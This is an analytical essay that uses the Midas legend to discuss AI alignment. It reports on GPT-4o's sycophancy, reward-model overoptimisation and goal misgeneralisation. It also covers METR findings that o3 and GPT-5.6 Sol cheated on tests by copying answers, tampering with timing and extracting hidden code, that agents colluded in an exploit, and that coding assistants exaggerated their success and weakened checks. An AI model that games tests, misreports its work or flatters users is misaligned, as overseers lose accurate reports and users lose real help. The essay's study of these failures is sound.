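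OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Such feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

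OpenAI did not want a model that flattered users, and its published rules for its models explicitly discourage flattery. It got one partly because it had rewarded users' approval as a proxy for helpfulness. The users who pressed the thumbs-up button presumably did like the answers, much as Midas liked the twig he turned to gold.

When OpenAI tested the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it probably missed the same problems as the reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the favourable results over the testers' unease. It later called that the wrong decision.

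The episode is evidence against the expectation that testing will catch a faulty objective before release. It fits better with LeCun's argument that people will notice the fault and correct it, since OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after it began the release. It is uncertain how much the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only that reward.

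### Optimising a model of people's judgement

In RLHF the reward comes from a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's judgements. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the system therefore maximises a model of human judgement and not the judgement itself. This can go wrong in two ways. People may approve of an answer that is bad for them, as they did with GPT-4o. The reward model may also mispredict what people would approve of, particularly when an answer is unlike any they have compared.

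In one harmless example of a reward model going wrong, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins oddly often, as Rogero recounts. OpenAI concluded that the tendency came from a reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The company then trained new models on some of those answers, which strengthened the tendency.

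In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimising too hard against a reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against one of these trained models, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. True utility also rose and then fell in the kingdom that made too much gold.

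Collecting more human judgements is the obvious remedy, but its benefit grows very slowly in the model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true value of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. Developers who make M comparisons learn about at most 2M answers, so they can do no better than choose the best of those. Once a batch of random draws is large, adding more draws raises the best value very little.

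A second limit comes from how far optimisation moves the system away from its original behaviour. Researchers measure this distance with a quantity called KL divergence, written K. If every answer that people compared is relevant to the question at hand, the average improvement, in standard deviations, can be no more than

√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M))).

With 600 comparisons, the largest possible improvement is about 3.8 standard deviations. With 500 times as many, or 300,000, it is only about 5.2. The formula also gives a stopping point. With 600 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 7.1. Generating 8,192 answers and keeping the one with the highest score corresponds to a K of about 8, which is past that point. Marklund and colleagues had proved that some safe amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it. Aouad and colleagues at least showed that this amount should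 grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences, then used them to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, the predicted curve, which follows the square root of the logarithm of M, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line and 99.0% for an ordinary logarithm. Because the ordinary logarithm fit almost as well, the experiment is stronger evidence for rapidly diminishing returns than for the exact formula. It also involved no human judges, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a system against the reward.

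More optimisation can make answers worse when it favours the particular ones that a reward model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a model still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and co-authors, who showed in 2025 that as optimisation increases, true quality may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

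Developers can look for those answers, ask people about them and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the last. Developers are better placed than Midas, who had only one wish, but they still need to stop optimising in time.

### Cheating with full knowledge of the request

For programming tasks, companies can often replace human approval with automatic tests. In June 2025, the AI evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that leading models had learned to exploit such tests. The report focuses on OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that copied the correct answer from the scoring software and interfered with the timing, so that the program appeared to run almost instantly.

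The rate of cheating varied widely between tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, but thought it might have missed some. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which may also have given it the idea. The RE-Bench problems may also have been harder.

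METR contrasted this with the boat, which could not have known that it was missing the point of the game. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to copy the answer fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, it reliably claimed that its cheating was acceptable.

Clearer instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19 of 20. It did so in 16 runs when asked not to cheat, and in 14 when told that researchers would use the program in work on Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, these differences may be due to chance. But the results are hard to blame on an incomplete wish, because o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when the user had ruled it out.

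This behaviour is closer to that of Bostrom's machine, which knows what its makers meant but pursues the goal they gave it, than to that of Midas's god, who never disregards the king's words. The goal here dates from training, because METR's own tests gave o3 no reward. METR inferred that cheating had earned reward during training and that o3 had carried the habit over to similar-looking tests. METR could not observe that training, but Rogero reprints some direct evidence for the inference, notes that OpenAI models wrote during training in which they decide to fudge a test instead of solving the problem.

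A year later, cheating made it hard to tell how capable a new model was. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

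| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

At forty hours a week, that is the difference between a job that takes a day and a half and one that takes nearly seven weeks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also cautioned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

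METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported some of it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR had made a similar point in 2025, warning that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses.

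The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the software scoring their test worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

Models also mislead people outside tests. In an August 2026 study cited by Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined real conversations between programmers and AI coding assistants. The assistants often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the conversations contained a severe case. Whether the problem grows with ability is less clear. Two of the studies Rogero compares found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception among one company's models, and a third found that they cheat less.

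### Would an assistant cook the cat?

Russell's kitchen robot fails for a different reason: it misses something that any person would take for granted. Language models are unlikely to make that mistake, because they have learned from a vast amount of writing about what people do and care about. Russell had hoped in 2015 that such writing would help machines learn human values. Pinker was largely right that a capable machine would understand ordinary requests, and o3's frank answers about its own cheating support him.

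It is harder to say how reliable this understanding is. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks in which the user leaves something important unsaid. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The assistant has to connect the AirPods, combine the two stereo channels, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound setting changes. The user mentions none of these settings. In the run the paper prints, the model took all these steps.

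The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied 72.7% of the requirements on average, but satisfied all of them in only 48.3% of the tasks. These scores are low for assistants that are supposed to know what people mean, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately made the tasks difficult. They revised drafts to make a leading model fail and discarded any task that all the leading models passed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models misunderstand everyday requests, and the discarded tasks suggest that models handle many easier ones well.

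The tasks closest to Russell's example involve irreversible harm. A user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose a current project or the only copy of a file. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these tasks but passed only half of them. A common reason models failed part of a task was that they had not checked circumstances they could easily have looked up. That is carelessness, whereas the tidy robot threw out the toys because doing so raised its score. The test did not let models ask the user a question, which is often sensible before deleting someone's files.

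A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The researchers then compared answers to pairs of questions, one with a hidden constraint and one without. A model that always picks the cautious option will do well when the constraint applies, but will give the same answer when it doesn't. Judged on these pairs, all ten models did worse than their ordinary accuracy scores suggested. Li and colleagues concluded that a hidden constraint "nudges decisions rather than governing them".

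The robot that cooks the cat is a poor prediction of how today's assistants would go wrong. The example depends on the machine lacking common knowledge about people, and language models have most of that knowledge. An assistant is more likely to delete the only copy of someone's thesis because it didn't check for a backup.

### Which parts of the analogy fit?

The analogy fits the companies that train AI systems better than it fits the people who use them. A company chooses something it can measure, and training increases it, sometimes in ways the company would have rejected. The boat, the flattering chatbot and the cheating programmer all resemble Midas's wish in this respect. A user can describe exactly what she wants and still suffer from a reward that somebody else chose, so wording requests more carefully doesn't solve much of the problem.

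The legend is less useful for explaining what the trained system ends up pursuing. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, led o3 to believe that people wanted one thing and the grading software would reward another. By Rogero's account, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training went on. On that evidence, o3 had come to pursue something close to the reward itself, as the simple version of the Midas argument would predict.

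Rogero reports that, in work at Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The researchers reduced this effect by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. If the same rewarded behaviour can leave a model more or less deceptive depending on its instructions, the reward alone is not enough to predict what the model will pursue. This differs from the Midas story, in which Bacchus stays the same after granting the wish, because training changes the system that carries out the next request.

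## What does the Midas story leave out?

Midas makes the wish, gets the gold and goes hungry. Because he bears the consequences of his own wish, the question of whose wishes should count never comes up, and he has every reason to regret a bad choice. Most AI systems affect people who had no part in choosing the objective.

### One king, one wish

Writing on Duck of Minerva in 2017, the political scientist Heather Roff imagined a "BFF app" meant to be its owner's best friend. The app decides its owner is stressed and clears her meetings, including those she needs to attend. When she asks the way to a lunch with a friend, it decides she has enough friends and takes her somewhere remote. In both cases the owner is the victim, as Midas was. Roff thought it would be far worse if the owner hated people and the app learned to serve that hatred. She concluded that an aligned machine must be able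 to tell when to refuse its user, which requires some grasp of other people's rights.

A reader replied below the post that real people's preferences already include the well-being of others, except in cases of extreme narcissism, so a machine that served one person properly would not disregard everyone else. This is a good reply, but it does not help when two decent people want incompatible things.

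Researchers have mostly postponed the case of more than one person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and the off-switch game each have one human player. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes this focus on "one-to-one" scenarios as partly a response to the technical difficulties, which are considerable even with a single operator.

Russell says the most common misunderstanding of his work is that he wants to install one ideal set of values in machines. In a passage from his 2019 book, quoted in Gardels's Noema Magazine article *Human-Compatible AI*, he proposes that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences. That would mean billions of models, but Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. He told Gardels that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect Chinese people's values when its action affected only them,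 and Americans' values when it affected only Americans. When an action affects both, whoever decides, whether a machine, the United Nations or God, has to make trade-offs.

Modelling each person's preferences separately avoids imposing one set of values on everybody, but adding those preferences up is harder than Russell suggests. Suppose a dam would be worth one point to each of nine villagers but would flood a tenth villager's farm, a loss of eight points. The total is +1, so the machine builds the dam. If the farmer's loss is really 16 points, the total is −7 and it should not. His behaviour doesn't show which number is right, just as making coffee every morning doesn't show whether a person's reward for it is 1 or 1,000. Somebody has to choose the scale and decide whether a total is a fair test when one person bears the whole loss.

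These are decisions about values in the ordinary sense. Russell makes one himself when he says that your right to life wins "every time" over a religious belief that requires killing you. Simply adding up everyone's preferences would not guarantee that, because enough believers could outweigh you.

He is more convincing when he says that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma". He argues that machines could resolve most dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe. Almost nobody wants the disaster that worries him most, so the question of whose values count matters less there than in everyday uses of AI.

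In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) suggested that theorists should handle disagreement by looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than trying to identify the true moral principles.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that fair principles or procedures would be enough. He begins with the principal–agent problem, as Shapiro and Shachter did in 2002, but considers many principals at once. Some are "shareholders", who build, regulate, use or profit from a system, and others are "stakeholders", whom it affects. A system can fail because its objective is wrong, which is almost all the Midas story is about. It can also fail because people cannot see or check what it is doing, or because it serves some principals at the expense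 of others.

LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. A police force wants less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which are a bad proxy because they reflect where police have been more than where crime occurs. The people who live in heavily policed districts also have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it, and a better proxy would not change that. LaCroix therefore sees alignment as a continuing problem of governance. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this.

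His account sorts failures well, but it defines alignment problems very broadly. Any difference in knowledge between a person and a machine can produce one, so the definition covers nearly every use of a machine. He also predicts that alignment will become harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. This is plausible but would be difficult to test if, as he holds, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for complex objectives.

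### What are "values"?

Russell uses "value" in the technical sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Because most people take the word to mean moral principles, he now prefers to talk about preferences. The name "AI alignment" also avoids the word, but leaves open what the machine should be aligned with.

Gabriel distinguishes six possible answers. In Midas's case, they might look like this.

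| Align the machine with | What it would aim at for Midas |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Turning everything he touches to gold |
| Intentions | Making him rich and able to enjoy it |
| Revealed preferences | What his past choices show, including ten days of feasting |
| Ideal preferences | What he would have asked for if he had thought about dinner |
| Interests | Keeping him well, whatever he asks for |
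| Values | Doing what is right, perhaps for his subjects too |

Bacchus followed Midas's instructions. Any of the other five would have left Midas able to eat, so the legend is a good argument against literal obedience but gives designers little help in choosing among those five.

Researchers working on value alignment often do not say what they mean by values or whose values they have chosen. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on the subject for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say which people's values the machine should follow. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions was unusually explicit, stating that the method aligned the model with a specific group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

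The sample partly explains these figures. Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four influential works on training AI with human feedback, so heavy use of preferences was likely. Pairs of readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. But a separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), supports the general complaint. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues found that definitions varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. They proposed defining value alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

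### Should a machine aim at preferences?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic, which they call the "preferentist" approach. As Smart and colleagues summarise it, the approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people try to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that matching a machine to data about preferences will make it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want richer models of how people with limited time and attention evaluate things and weigh their values against one another.

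A smoker may buy a packet of cigarettes every morning and wish she did not want them. A machine that learns from her purchases will keep her supplied. If it gives more weight to her wish to stop, it has to choose which of her preferences to treat as what she really wants, and the preferences alone do not determine that. The machine might also change what she wants, as Lanier's recommendation engine did, and then satisfy the new preference perfectly.

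In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad object more bluntly that some people are sociopaths and sadists, so it is far from obvious that a machine should serve human preferences.

Relying on preferences has one great advantage, however, which is that designers don't need a theory of people's true interests. A designer with such a theory could use it to overrule people who understand their own lives much better. Russell also recognises many of the difficulties with preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his book on antisocial preferences, changing preferences and conflicts between people. They disagree with him about whether to solve these problems within the approach or abandon it.

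A compromise would be to treat a person's preferences as evidence of what is good for her, just as a CIRL robot already treats her wishes as evidence of what she prefers. But the robot would then need some idea of what "good" means, which talking about preferences was supposed to avoid.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even if everyone agreed on the goal, a trained system might not pursue it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the Midas kind of failure "goal misspecification" and distinguishes it from "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training.

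In one experiment described there, researchers wanted an agent to collect a coin and rewarded it for doing so. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. An agent that headed for the coin and one that headed for that location would have earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not determine which of the two the researchers would get.

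The agent might have been bad at finding coins in unfamiliar places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a check on that explanation. Researchers rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching cheese, then tested it on levels where the cheese was not in the corner. They also scored it for reaching the corner, a reward they had never used in training. The results suggest that mice that failed to get the cheese could still reach the corner, and so had kept their skills but were using them for something else.

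*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to current uses of AI. Developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The system may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to predict what a human engineer would say about the code. Both methods match the labels perfectly in training. They give different answers when somebody writes faulty code designed to fool the engineer, which is when the developers most need a correct answer.

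The King Midas problem can still arise after this change. A powerful machine that had learned to seek the corner would have a goal that left out cheese, and what Russell says about omitted variables would apply to it. But his advice to specify the objective more carefully would not help, because the training objective was already right.

Varying the training is a better remedy. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 100, an agent that always goes to the old location can collect at most 99 coins, while one that looks for the coin can collect 100. This gives the second agent a slight advantage in training. But the designers have to realise that location might matter when they choose the training examples, which takes much the same foresight that Midas lacked.

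### Wishes that harm other people

The Midas story leaves out deliberate misuse. Midas is careless but means no harm, and his wish goes wrong because what he asks for differs from what he wants. Someone who misuses AI may ask for exactly what they want. If Midas had wished for a plague on a neighbouring kingdom, a perfectly obedient Bacchus would have sent one, and a better understanding of what the king wanted would only have made it deadlier.

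Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, explains why refusing harmful requests is only a partial answer. He describes a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but would give up on an unfamiliar one. An AI assistant explains how the target's software works, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each request is permissible alone, but together the answers may make the attack possible. Großmann also cites a game-theoretic result by Mattsson and co-authors that if a machine cannot distinguish honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest user also helps the malicious one.

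Russell's original argument was about machines that do harm nobody asked for, so misuse could be treated as a separate problem. But a machine that refuses to help a criminal puts someone else's values ahead of its user's. Anyone who wants an aligned machine to resist misuse therefore has to say whose values should come first.

The legend is also a poor guide to companies. Midas begs for release because he himself is starving. Suppose a video app earns its owner £3 for every extra hour a user watches late at night, and the lost sleep costs the user £5. From the owner's point of view, the app's objective is missing nothing. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment in such cases, where the people who profit from a system are not the people it affects.

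Russell expected manufacturers to get human values right because nobody would buy a robot that cooked the family cat. That incentive is much weaker when the robot harms someone other than its owner, such as a neighbour. Sometimes a company's interests coincide with other people's, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within days. When they do not, engineers can build exactly what the company wants without preventing harm to others.

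Smart and colleagues are suspicious of alignment research for a related reason. They quote a 2025 critique by Dai, who argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". They also report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed its training method was value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the claim.

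The legend can be extended to companies, with society as Midas, the company as the machine, and profit as the badly chosen wish. The comparison is reasonable, but it changes the remedy from better machine objectives to laws, taxes and liability. For example, American cars got catalytic converters because of emissions laws.

### Is alignment neither solvable nor sufficient?

Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes three claims. People have no single, stable set of values for a machine to match. Even if they choose a definite target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it everywhere. And a system that did meet it could still contribute to serious harm.

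In arguing for the first claim, Großmann warns against hindsight. If people see harm and then conclude that nobody intended it, they can call almost any failure "misalignment". He wants them to specify the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time. By this standard, it is hard to say whether Bacchus was misaligned. Bacchus did what Midas asked, but not what Midas would have endorsed on reflection, and Midas never said which of these was the target.

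For the second claim, Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal about checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For ordinary feed-forward neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer. Testing covers only a finite number of cases, and rare failures add up. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail about a thousand times a day.

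These proofs concern arbitrary systems, but engineers can choose which systems to build. No procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs will. Großmann accepts that worst-case results leave room for success in restricted settings. "Not solvable" therefore means "not guaranteed in general", a much weaker claim than his title suggests. The lack of a general guarantee is still a serious problem for Russell's hope of machines "provably aligned with human values", and for anyone who expects to certify a model only once.

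It is less of a problem for someone who wants failures to be rare and mild enough to live with. Großmann replies that even rare failures accumulate at scale, but a thousand rude answers a day do much less harm than a thousand deleted theses.

The third claim is the strongest. Suppose 100,000 residents each ask an assistant to write a thoughtful objection to a building plan. Every assistant does exactly what its user wants, but the planning office can no longer read all its post. Großmann points out that many institutions depend on tasks like writing an objection taking time and effort. The Midas story can't illustrate this kind of harm because it contains only one wish.

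He also cites experiments on groups of AI agents. Shen and co-authors built organisations from models trained to follow the ethical principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but followed the principles less well. Großmann admits that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start, so they do not establish that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. The attack on Hugging Face suggests how being in a group can make an agent behave worse. According to METR, which Großmann quotes, one agent recognised that the exploit was outside the intended scope but decided to continue, partly because of "peers doing it".

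One objection is that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify the catastrophic risks in advance. That is a reasonable worry about harm that builds up gradually through institutions, but it does not show that alignment is useless against dangers people have already identified. He advises monitoring the effects of AI on society, keeping those who deploy it accountable, and preparing institutions now instead of waiting for a solution that may never come. This is compatible with continuing alignment research, which he also considers useful.

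### Would an intelligent machine make paperclips?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks the paperclip machine could not exist. He starts from living things, which must constantly maintain themselves or die. Natural selection has given them many partial guides to survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before finding out whether it is poisonous. The guides work in different situations and often conflict, and no part of the animal adds them up into a single utility function. Heylighen regards the conflict as useful because each guide keeps the animal from following the others to extremes.

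Language models have no body to maintain and get their goals from users, so Heylighen concludes, as Pinker and LeCun did, that they have no drive to dominate anyone. Unlike Pinker and LeCun, he also has an argument against instrumental goals. A machine cannot examine every possible plan. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. An intelligent system needs some way of ignoring nearly everything, and Heylighen argues that values provide it. A machine that cared only about paperclips would be overwhelmed by the number of possible plans long before it could conquer the world.

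In his view, language models avoid the frame problem by continuing a text in plausible ways. Because they learn from human writing, they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. If he is right, Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal does not apply to these models.

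This is a good account of why a chatbot would not cook the cat, but Heylighen's own chess example counts against the wider conclusion. Chess programs cannot search 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat every human player while pursuing the single goal of winning. Their way of ignoring most moves serves that goal and contains no human values. Heylighen also makes instrumental goals sound harder than they are. He argues convincingly that no machine could list and remove every obstacle, from termites to meteorites, but Russell's coffee robot had to deal with only one.

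Recent models are also trained to do more than predict human text. Heylighen discusses training with human feedback, but mainly as a way to make answers more satisfactory. Companies also reward models for results, and o3 cheated on programming tests, which few programmers would recommend, even though it recognised that the user would not want it to.

Heylighen himself warns that the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes, which could recreate the King Midas problem. So on his account the problem remains, but it depends on how developers train the system. This view fits the evidence from trained models better than his claim that a catastrophe is "astronomically implausible".

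He makes one exception to his optimism, for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to people. They might then evolve aims that nobody had given them, even by mistake, and compete with humans for electricity.
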